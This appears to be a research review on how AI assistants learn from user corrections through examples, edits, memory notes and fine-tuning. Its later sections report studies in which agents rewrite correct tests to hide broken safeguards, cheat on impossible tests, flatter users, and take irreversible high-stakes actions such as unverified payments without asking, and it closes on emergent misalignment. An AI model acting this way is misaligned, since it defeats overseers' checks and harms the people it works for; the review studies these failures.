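| Mistake | Example | Times found | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Picking out long words without first giving their lengths | 92 | 30 |
| Ambiguous examples | Teaching "not divisible by 4" without including a number like 2 | 29 | 11 |
| Inconsistent or unsupported values | Typing "FTFT" instead of "F,T,F,T" | 28 | 8 |
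| Unnecessary step | Adding a row that the result doesn't depend on | 15 | 5 |
| Formula instead of an example | Typing "Input+1" in a cell meant for a number | 11 | 7 |
| Inconsistent program | Teaching steps that each work but together do the wrong thing | 3 | 2 |
| Empty case | Leaving a column blank | 2 | 0 |

He reports 246 mistakes in total, although the counts for the seven types add up to only 180.

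The most common mistake, leaving out a step, happened mainly because the 2017 system could learn only one simple operation at a time. A current language model doesn't need a separate row of word lengths. But ambiguous examples are still a problem, even with better models. In the "not divisible by 4" task, people started with an example that turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5. This also fits "not divisible by 2", so they had to include a number such as 2, which is even but not divisible by 4. Eight of the thirty people needed several attempts, and three of those eight gave up. The wrong-address letter serves the same purpose for the reviewer as the number 2 does here.

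Telling people what is wrong with their examples may help, but the evidence is mixed. In the same study, some participants received messages containing a guess at what they were trying to do and a suggested fix. When the task was to find words longer than two letters, 93% of them succeeded, compared with 27% of those who were told only how many programs fitted. But this comparison covers only the people who finished. In a later experiment with 133 people, Lee found that such messages did not significantly affect how many tasks people completed.

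So the reviewer should probably make the first few edits herself, because she knows which errors matter to her. After that, the assistant is better placed to find letters that distinguish between the remaining rules, and a random sample can catch what both have missed.

### An edit with its reason

The people who typed "Input+1" were trying to tell the computer the rule. That was the most informative thing they had written, but the system couldn't use it because it accepted only examples.

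An earlier experiment by Lee suggests when stating a rule is easier than demonstrating it. Sixteen amateur programmers solved small problems both by giving examples and by assembling the program from ready-made operations. Adding two lists of numbers took them 13 seconds on average with the operations and 17 with examples. Finding the parts of a web page that contained a keyword, which needed several operations, took 112 seconds with the operations and 55 with examples. In general, examples were faster for problems that needed several steps but not for one-step problems.

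The reviewer's rule is easy to state, so she should write "this was the customer's fault, so don't apologise" next to her edit. If she wanted the letters to sound warmer, editing a few might be easier than describing the tone exactly. A reason can also be more informative than further examples. Si and colleagues found that short explanations moved GPT-3 further towards the intended rule than extra examples did.

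However, she can get the reason wrong. Suppose she writes "no apologies in letters about money" because she is thinking only of late payments. If the assistant has both her remark and her edits, it can check the remark against the edits. For example, it can show her a letter about a double charge whose apology she approved yesterday and ask whether she wants to remove that apology.

She may also not know her reason until she has read more letters. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who graded language model outputs to build automatic graders. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, and some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs they had seen. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

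For example, the reviewer might come across a customer who paid late because the company's payment page was down. Until then, she had treated every late payment as the customer's fault. She keeps this apology and starts asking what caused each delay. Some of her earlier edits may now be wrong by her new standard, but the assistant still counts them as evidence. If it eliminates every rule that contradicts an edit, it may have no rules left. If it weighs all the edits equally, it will learn a mixture of her old and new standards.

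Storing the date and reason with each correction would help. When a new edit conflicts with an old one, the assistant could show her both and ask which she still agrees with. It shouldn't assume the newer edit is right, because she may have made a mistake. Both edits may also be right, if she knew something that wasn't in the letter.

### Edits that the input cannot explain

A correct edit can still be a bad example for the assistant to learn from. The reviewer deletes apologies because of lawsuits, but the letters don't mention the lawsuits, so the assistant can only learn to delete apologies for no visible reason.

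Such edits seem to be common in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied an AI scribe, which drafts a note from a patient's visit for a clinician to edit. All the researchers have ties to Abridge, which makes such scribes. They looked at 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties and estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician may have examined the patient without describing the findings aloud, or talked to a colleague afterwards.

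The 45% is a rough estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 notes and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With so few notes checked, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half, and even a third would be too many to ignore. That range doesn't count notes the model failed to flag.

Jeong and colleagues sort edits along three axes:

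- A *clinical* edit changes the medical content, such as a diagnosis or a dose, while a *non-clinical* edit changes only the wording or layout.
- A clinical edit is *grounded* if the model's input supports it and *ungrounded* if it doesn't.
- A *global* edit is one that most clinicians would make, while a *personal* edit reflects one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

GPT-5.5 split each edited document into single edits and labeled them. It agreed with experts on 75% of edits about whether the edit was clinical or non-clinical. It agreed with them about whether an edit was grounded or ungrounded on 78% of the edits to one model's drafts, and on about the same share for two other models. But it agreed with them about whether an edit was global or personal on only 52% of 25 edits. The labels in that sample were split almost evenly, so random guessing would have done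 about as well. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with all three giving the same answer for only 64% of these edits.

Real clinicians' edits are confidential, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from public hospital records. Three small open models wrote summaries of patients' hospital stays from the earlier notes in each record. GPT-5.5 then took the clinician's role and edited each draft to match the content, and then the style, of the summary that a real clinician had written for the same patient, so the medical details it added were real. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable.

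The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries, either as they were or after undoing the ungrounded edits. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they also undid only a random subset of these edits.

| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Overlap with the clinician's summary (0 to 1) | Statements that the record supports | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
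| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| All edits labelled ungrounded undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries look more like a clinician's but much less faithful to the record. The other two models showed the same pattern. The loss of faithfulness makes sense, because a model that learns to include a lab result absent from its input has to invent one. Filtering kept 93% of the gain in overlap for Qwen and restored most of the faithfulness, even though the summaries were twice as long as before training.

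The results also suggest that a filter doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Undoing only half of the ungrounded edits helped, and the full filter worked well even though GPT-5.5 disagreed with the experts on more than a fifth of its labels.

Overlap with clinicians' summaries was highest after training on the raw edits, so anyone who checked only overlap would have missed the damage.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary more faithful to the record than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. A model trained without the ungrounded edits did better than the untrained model in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. With the personal edits removed as well, the trained model did better in five cases, equally well in one and worse in four. Ten patients are too few to rank the two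 filters, but enough to support the warning about raw edits.

The damage could well be smaller in practice. The simulated edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, and a busy clinician probably adds much less. Some hospital notes may also be missing from the public records, which would make edits look ungrounded when they weren't. GPT-5.5 both made the edits and filtered them, but the main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering.

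The discarded edits can still be useful to the system's developers. If clinicians keep adding lab results, the developers can give the model access to those results, and similar edits will then be grounded. Similarly, the letter assistant could learn the reviewer's rule about lawsuits if the company gave the assistant access to its legal files.

### Edits that reflect one person's taste

Jeong and colleagues removed personal edits because their model was meant for all clinicians. An assistant that works for one person should learn those edits. Whether a correction should spread can therefore depend on the user as well as the document. For example, a preference for bullet points may apply to all of one doctor's notes but none of her colleague's.

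Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, try to infer such preferences. In their framework, PRELUDE, each user has a hidden preference that varies with the kind of document, and the system tries to reduce how much the user has to edit. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference behind an edit. When the user asks for a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, combines their preference descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

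In tests on summaries and emails, CIPHER reduced editing more than the other methods tested. However, it spreads an edit to documents it rates as similar, which may not be the ones the edit should apply to. For example, a late-payment letter is more like a letter about a double charge than one about a wrong address, because the first two are about bills. An assistant that learned "do not apologise" from the late-payment letter could therefore wrongly apply it to the double-charge letter and fail to apply it to the wrong-address letter, where it should.

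The tests also used a simulated user whose preferences were fixed in advance and who knew nothing about lawsuits. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works when a user changes her mind or knows about a lawsuit. Jeong and colleagues similarly criticize the simulated edits for not being based on how real people edit.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse how to train a model on edits like these. Let x be the request, y the model's draft and y′ the user's edited version. The same edit can then serve as three kinds of feedback:

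- as a *model answer*, so that the model learns to write y′ when it sees x;
- as a *preference*, so that the model learns to favour y′ over y;
- as a *cost*, so that the model learns to avoid drafts that need a lot of editing.

If the user fixes only the worst sentence, the edited text y′ may still be poor, and a model that imitates it will learn the remaining faults. Treating the edit as a preference assumes only that y′ is better than the original y, which can be true even if both are bad. The edit cost measures how much the user changed but not what she changed, so deleting one harmful sentence can count for less than rewriting three dull ones.

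Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. They therefore train several models in different ways and let the user's later edits decide between them. For each new request, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

average editing cost so far − α × √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of requests so far, N is the number of times the system has used that model and α is a constant. The second term favours models that the system has rarely tried, so that one bad draft doesn't rule out a model for good. In tests based on the summary and email tasks of Gao and colleagues, this kind of combination did better than any single type of feedback.

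This method still treats an unedited draft as perfect, even if the user only skimmed it. The analysis also assumes that, apart from random variation, edits depend only on the request and the draft, so it doesn't separately account for an edit that adds a lab result only the clinician has seen. Learning from preferences doesn't solve this problem, because the preferred version still contains the result. With either kind of feedback, a designer would have to filter out such edits before training.

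## Storing corrections as notes and rules

An agent can also store a correction as text, without training. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that current products tend to use memories and similar editable parts because people can limit, inspect and reverse changes to them. But an agent that has stored a correction may still fail to apply it, or may apply it where it shouldn't.

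Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." The table uses this example, adapted from *TellOnce*, to show four ways the correction can reach a later session.

| Form | What the agent has in the later session | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The whole earlier conversation | The agent has to work out the rule again each time |
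| Self-written note | "Remove temporary and debug files before stopping" | The note can be broader or narrower than the complaint |
| Retrieved memory | "The user prefers cleanup of debug files", if a search finds it | The search can miss it |
| Scoped rule with a check | A rule for tasks that may create files, and an inspection of the folder before the agent finishes | The rule or the check can be wrong |

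Suppose the user asks for a log of a fault to study. The log is a near-scope case, because it is a debug file that she wants to keep. An agent can see from the transcript that she was complaining about leftovers, but the note contains only an instruction to remove debug files. A scoped rule has a place for the exception, but this helps only if someone records it.

### Knowing a correction without following it

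*TellOnce* collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. It identified 142 cases in which a correction could be paired with behaviour that violated it. It turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 preference checks, removed the preferences from the task instructions, and built the agents' memories and rules from the other 123 cases. Six models then attempted the tasks.

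| What the agent received | Preference checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Even when agents were given every rule, they violated 45% of the preferences. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then finished the task without following it. The paper calls this the *access–compliance gap*. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help, so the main problem probably wasn't finding the right rule in a list of 29.

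The 16-point gain in the last row combines the effects of two changes, giving the rules explicit conditions and adding a checker that compared the agent's work with them. The percentages are for one user's preferences, and another user's could be easier or harder to follow.

### Turning a complaint into a rule

The system in *TellOnce* first decides whether a message contains a lasting correction. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so the system doesn't store it. For a lasting correction, a language model extracts four things, which must rest on the user's own words. From the letter reviewer's remark "this was the customer's fault, so don't apologise", it might extract:

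- *behaviour:* leave out the apology
- *scope:* letters to customers
- *conditions:* the customer caused the problem
- *exceptions:* none so far

The system then compares the result with its existing rules, so that a later correction can revise an old rule instead of contradicting it.

Next, the system tries to build a check for the rule. An ordinary program can check a simple requirement, such as a word limit, while a language model checks a rule that takes judgement. If the rule is clear but the system can't build a reliable check, the agent receives the rule as guidance only. If the rule's meaning is still ambiguous, it stays inactive and the agent doesn't receive it.

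Before using a check, the system generates three to nine test cases. For the apology rule, these could include a wrong-address letter without an apology, which complies, one with an apology, which violates the rule, and a double-charge letter, to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every case. It can revise a failed check up to three times.

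These cases test whether the check matches the rule, but not whether the rule matches what the user meant. If the system had mistakenly stored "never apologise", a check that enforced it perfectly would pass. That error has to be prevented earlier, when the system extracts the rule.

The researchers tested extraction on 192 instructions. The system rejected all 48 that applied to a single task and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that it should have stored, and two model judges agreed that 105 of the 120 kept their full meaning. The system did much better than the agents' own notes in the experiments described below. However, the test instructions followed eight fixed patterns, and real complaints are messier.

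During a task, the system can check a proposed action, a file the agent has just changed, or the final reply. It can block the action or ask for a revision, up to three times per user message in the main tests. If there isn't enough evidence, it records the result as unknown and lets the agent continue.

In the main tests, the system learned from one set of tasks and then worked on new ones without further corrections. Language models played three users with different preferences. The ClawArena tasks take multiple rounds in a changing workspace, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference. Of the rival memory systems, PGMem followed preferences best.

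| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | All learned rules as text | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
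| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

On the travel tasks, well-written rules accounted for most of the reduction in violations, and selecting and checking the rules cut violations by only another 3 to 4 points. On ClawArena, selecting and checking them cut violations by another 17 to 20 points. Task scores were about the same as those of the other methods.

Real users may be harder to learn from than simulated ones. In a comparison with five real people, the simulation was good at predicting when a person would correct the agent, but its feedback identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. Long use could also cause problems, because the share of relevant rules that the system selected fell from 93% to 80% as the number of stored rules grew from 47 to 497.

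The violation rate is also a poor measure of overgeneralization, because it counts only failures to follow a preference where it applies. *BenchPreS* (2026) finds a similar gap in how developers train personalized models. The training seems to do much to encourage models to follow preferences, but little to teach them when not to.

### Where a note loses its scope

Liang and colleagues measured the opposite error. They call it the *memory trap*, in which an agent overgeneralizes from a harmless interaction and later does something unsafe or unreliable. Besides the scope warranted by the history, sc(H), and the situations in which the agent acts on the memory, sc_π(m), they define the note's stated scope, sc(m), which contains the situations that its wording covers. An error can then enter at two points:

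- A *write-time* error occurs when the note covers situations that the history doesn't justify, so that sc(m) contains something outside sc(H).
- A *read-time* error occurs when the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

Suppose the letter assistant writes itself the note "do not apologise to customers" and follows it exactly. Every apology it wrongly removes then results from a write-time error. If the note were "do not apologise when the customer is at fault" and the assistant still cut the apology from a double-charge letter, that would be a read-time error, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong with the note if she read it.

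A raw transcript is the history itself, so it has the same scope. Any overgeneralization from a transcript must therefore happen when the model reads it, which lets researchers distinguish this error from overgeneralization introduced when a note is written.

### Permission for small chores

The main experiment began with the chores described in the opening section, during which users told agents to stop asking for confirmation. Each agent then started a new session with the note it had written and a task with much higher stakes. A model rated the stakes of each task out of ten. The median was 2 for the 20 chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file, and 9 for the new tasks.

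In 200 of the new tasks, the agent would find a reason to ask the user before acting if it looked around. In another 100, no user was available, but the agent could find the problem by running an optional check. In every task, the agent had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

Without a memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, Sonnet had noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It then sent a batch of payments worth about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

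The notes also made agents skip checks that wouldn't have disturbed anyone, even though the user had only asked not to be interrupted. The agents applied this permission, which was given for coding, to everyday tasks as well. One agent cancelled a care visit without mentioning that the relative who was supposed to take over had no training on record.

A remark about speed had a similar effect. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes tied the remark to the current task. With such notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs.

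Most of the permission notes were broader than the user's instruction, but relatively narrow notes weren't much safer. On a breadth scale from 0 to 4, notes rated 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes rated 4. The instructions had a median rating of 1, so some of the narrower notes were still too broad. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes led to more unsafe actions.

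Keeping the full transcript avoids errors made when writing notes, but it doesn't make an agent safe. Transcripts usually did less harm than notes, but still raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On tasks about a single item, these two models acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. Other tasks asked the agent to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. For example, a batch of disability assessments wrongly marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed, because the request for evidence had reached him in a format he couldn't read. On these batch tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either form of memory. For Opus 4.7 and 4.8, transcripts were slightly worse than notes. Liang and colleagues don't know why.

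### Kindness, strictness and stale tests

The same thing happened with requests about feedback. In one experiment, users described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. The agents wrote notes and later judged the users' work on other subjects. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose the better of two poems and the user had supposedly written the weaker one, it chose the user's poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. It also missed 29% of the errors in users' mathematical solutions, up from 22%. Opus 4.7 often accepted one user's claim that 66/1326 equals 12/221 (it is 11/221), a mistake it usually caught without a memory.

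Other users complained that lenient feedback had hurt them and asked for rigour. Notes based on these requests led agents to find flaws in sound arguments. The rate of false criticism rose from 4% or less to 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 60% for Opus 4.7 and 64% for Sonnet 5. A user who asks for strict feedback may well want it on everything, so applying the note to a new argument isn't necessarily a mistake, but the user presumably didn't want the agent to invent faults.

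In the third experiment, agents repaired out-of-date software tests. The program was correct, so changing the test was the right repair. After ten such sessions, the agents faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The agents should have kept the failing test and reported the problem. Instead, they often rewrote the test to accept the faulty result, which would have looked like an improvement to a reviewer who checked only whether the tests passed.

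Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The table shows these results beside those from the permission experiment. Each pair of percentages compares agents without a memory to agents with their own notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks | Broken safeguards hidden | Rise in cheating on ImpossibleBench |
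|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% → 79% | 11% → 78% | 4 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% → 58% | 12% → 77% | 19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% | 16 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% → 16% | 5% → 41% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 1 point |

Greater capability alone doesn't explain the pattern. Opus 4.8 acted unsafely and hid safeguards less often than Opus 4.7, but its cheating rate rose far more, from 29% to 74%. Fable 5, the strongest Claude model tested, resisted in all three columns, but its notes still made it reject more than half of the sound arguments.

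Transcripts did much less damage than notes in the safeguard experiment. Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the broken safeguards with its notes and under 1% with transcripts. A typical note said that the program was frozen and that the agent should update any test that disagreed with it. Updating the test had been right because the program had changed intentionally and the test was out of date, but the note could leave that reason out. Transcripts still raised the share of broken safeguards that Sonnet 4.6 hid from 11% to 45%.

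The researchers built these tasks to provoke the failure, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use. Each agent also received its memory automatically, while many deployed agents search a large store for relevant memories.

### Other evidence of both errors

Write-time errors also appear in other agents. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had saved from earlier conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed. When a stored proposal had a limited scope, OpenJarvis kept the limit in only 4% to 11% of cases. If the letter assistant made the first kind of error, it might suggest dropping all apologies, get no reply and record the suggestion as the reviewer's wish.

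*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines read-time errors by testing whether agents can tell when a memory should affect an answer. In one task, a user's liking for concise writing shouldn't make the agent ignore the detailed requirements of a team report. For three memory systems running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory, so a better search wouldn't have prevented them.

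Updated preferences were especially difficult. When Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, the agent answered correctly 53% of the time. When it retrieved both the old and new preferences, accuracy fell to 26%. So if the letter reviewer changes her mind about late payments, adding a second note may not be enough.

Deleting the old note can also cause problems. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to avoid answers that relied on a withdrawn preference. A record marked "retracted" let it recognize the old preference in several wordings. The agent couldn't have recognized them without the record, and it might have followed the preference if the record hadn't been marked.

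A user who finds a bad note should edit the note, because objecting to it in conversation may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compared editing with objecting in conversation as ways to correct claims that agents had saved from users, and editing worked better. Two rounds of editing reduced the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another.

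### Making corrections stick without spreading them

The easiest way to stop an agent from misusing corrections is to make it use them less, but then it ignores them where they apply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a search that supplied only memories similar enough to the user's question. As the required similarity rose from 0% to 60%, the share of cases in which an unrelated memory distorted the answer fell from 50% to 0%, but the share in which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

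Warnings have a similar drawback. Xiang and colleagues told agents to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation available, this improved accuracy by about 32 points when a memory conflicted with evidence. But when agents should have used the memory, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the systems tested. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

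For the letter reviewer, a similarity search like CIPHER's would probably reach double charges before wrong addresses, so no threshold would include wrong addresses without also including double charges. The condition "the customer caused the problem" includes wrong addresses and excludes double charges, so it reduces both errors.

The two errors don't always trade off between models either, because a model with better judgement can make fewer of both. Among the 18 models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 let unrelated memories distort its answers in 18% of cases and failed to use helpful ones in only 2%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 59% for both errors.

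Grouping a system's memories by topic can help a little. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories under headings such as health, work and family, and let a model add headings where needed. Misuse of unrelated memories fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, from about 56%, and failure to use helpful ones fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. Headings wouldn't separate late payments from double charges, though, since both belong under billing.

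For such cases, it may be more useful to have the agent decide whether to use each memory before it answers. When models in *BenchPreS* successfully withheld a preference, they often listed the stored preferences in their written reasoning, checked whether each suited the recipient and task, and excluded those that didn't. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has the model output this decision separately, labeling each preference "apply" or "suppress". A developer can then see whether the model chose the wrong label or chose the right one and ignored it in its answer.

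An agent must also be able to question a correction even when it applies to the task at hand. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose simulated users made small, plausible code changes that conflicted with the task. The average solve rate of nine models was 7.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. Among the runs that failed after such an edit on tasks the model had solved alone, 63% still had the user's wrong code active at the end. Small helpful edits made almost no difference, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop.

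Agents that challenged the edits tended to lose less, but an agent that distrusted every edit would also discard good corrections. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost less than two points, so strong agents can often cope with a wrong edit. But 28% of the examined runs in which an agent acted against the edit still failed. The agent also has to repair the code correctly and test the result.

Liang and colleagues similarly propose training models to treat stored preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high, and to write notes that record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. They also suggest that the software around an agent store the scope of each memory and ask the user before a remembered preference authorises an irreversible action. They tested none of these proposals and warn that developers should judge any such fix by what agents do as well as by what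 their notes contain.

An agent that asked before every irreversible action would ignore the correction the user had just given, because deleting the stale to-do file was also irreversible. A better rule might be to ask only when the stakes are well above those of the chore the user had permitted. The stakes ratings suggest that a model can often tell the difference, but the agent would have to inspect the task first, and with some of the notes it acted before looking.

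## Training corrections into a model

A company can also train a correction into the model's weights, but then the reviewer can't read it as she could a note. Training makes small changes to a huge number of weights, and she can't tell from those changes which letters the correction applies to.

### Why a weight update has no stated scope

Fine-tuning proceeds in *gradient steps*. For each example, the training software moves every weight slightly in the direction that makes the wanted output more likely. The model uses the same weights to write all its other letters, so each step changes those letters too.

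Let g(a) be the gradient for letter a, which lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability that the model leaves out the apology. After a small step of size η on letter a, the log-probability of leaving out the apology in another letter b changes by about

η × g(a) · g(b)

The dot product multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. Whatever the reviewer intended, it is large when both letters depend on the same weights in the same way, which tends to happen when the model represents them with the same internal features.

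In a toy model, the assistant adds up the weights of whichever of three features are present: the text is a letter to a customer, it concerns a bill, and the customer is at fault. It apologises if the total is high enough. Training on the edited late-payment letter, which has all three features, lowers each weight by 1. If the reviewer also approves the apology in a double-charge letter, training on that letter raises the first two weights by 1, since the customer is not at fault.

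| Letter | Features | Change in score after the edit | After the edit and the approved apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | Letter, bill, fault | −3 | −1 |
| Wrong address | Letter, fault | −2 | −1 |
| Double charge | Letter, bill | −2 | 0 |
| Parcel the company lost | Letter | −1 | 0 |

Training on the edit alone pushes the model away from apologizing equally in both letters, though only the wrong-address letter should lose its apology and the double-charge letter should keep it. Adding the approved apology to the training cancels the changes to "letter" and "bill". Only the change to "fault" remains, which matches the rule she means.

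A real model has far more features, and they aren't labeled. If the model has no feature for fault, the training has to change something else.

### Two methods for a handful of corrections

Plain fine-tuning on a few edited texts tends to overfit to them. *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that makes better use of fewer than ten demonstrations, which can be texts that a user wrote or drafts that she edited. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes new drafts for the same requests, and DITTO treats the user's text as better than each of these drafts. It trains the model on these comparisons, has the improved model write more drafts, and repeats the process.

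Ten demonstrations can produce thousands of comparisons this way, because the model can always write another draft. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair the user's text with the current model's drafts, 20% pair it with older drafts, and 10% pair newer drafts with older ones. The last group relies on the model improving with each round, which isn't guaranteed but usually happened in practice.

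On Mistral 7B, a small open model, DITTO's win rate averaged 11 percentage points higher than plain fine-tuning's and 33 points higher than that of putting the examples in the prompt. It also varied less across the ten authors in one collection of writing, from 58% to 82%, compared with 18% to 86% for plain fine-tuning. In a study with 16 people who edited emails drafted by GPT-4, DITTO beat the prompts they wrote themselves by 28 points. Current models follow prompts much better than Mistral 7B did, so DITTO's lead over prompting could well be smaller now.

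All of DITTO's comparisons come from requests that the user demonstrated, so its training data has no examples of where her style should not apply. If she demonstrates curt emails to colleagues, nothing in the data discourages the model from writing a curt letter of condolence.

C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues published in 2024, does include such examples. It starts from a single sentence of feedback. GPT-4 lists topics where the feedback might matter and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each, while unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all of them, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises

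L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

The *DPO* term, named after direct preference optimization, applies the feedback. For a prompt x with an original answer y⁻ and a revised answer y⁺, it is

−log σ( log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This term shrinks as the model comes to favour the revised answer over the original one more than it did before training. DITTO uses the same kind of loss for its comparisons.

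The two *SFT* (supervised fine-tuning) terms keep the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. Each is −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's own answer, so it grows if the model becomes less likely to give that answer. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms for unrelated and near-scope prompts, respectively. The near-scope term has the same role as the approved apology in the toy model.

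Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B. In the table, adherence is how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. Unwanted change is how much the model's answers shifted, in either direction, where the feedback did not apply.

| Method | Adherence in scope | Unwanted change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
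| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with original answers held in place | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO term alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, all three terms | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The paper describes the gain over prompting as a 30% cut in overgeneralization, and in these scores unwanted change falls by 0.35. Training with the DPO term alone gave the worst results, both in following the feedback where it applied and in avoiding unwanted change elsewhere, so the examples of where the feedback doesn't apply seem to have helped the model learn the feedback itself. But when the researchers constrained the model too tightly on those out-of-scope prompts, by trying to preserve its full range of probabilities for each next word, it followed the feedback much less where it did apply.

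They also trained a separate *adapter*, a small set of add-on weights, for each of two pieces of feedback. Adding the two adapters together worked almost as well as using each alone. They tested only ten pairs, which doesn't show whether the method would still work with fifty corrections from a reviewer.

These scores are out of date, but one weakness of the method doesn't depend on the model's age. GPT-4 had to guess the scope of a correction from one sentence. If the reviewer wrote only "don't apologise", GPT-4 might well treat letters about double charges as in scope and generate hundreds of them, and training on them would teach the model her mistake.

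### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

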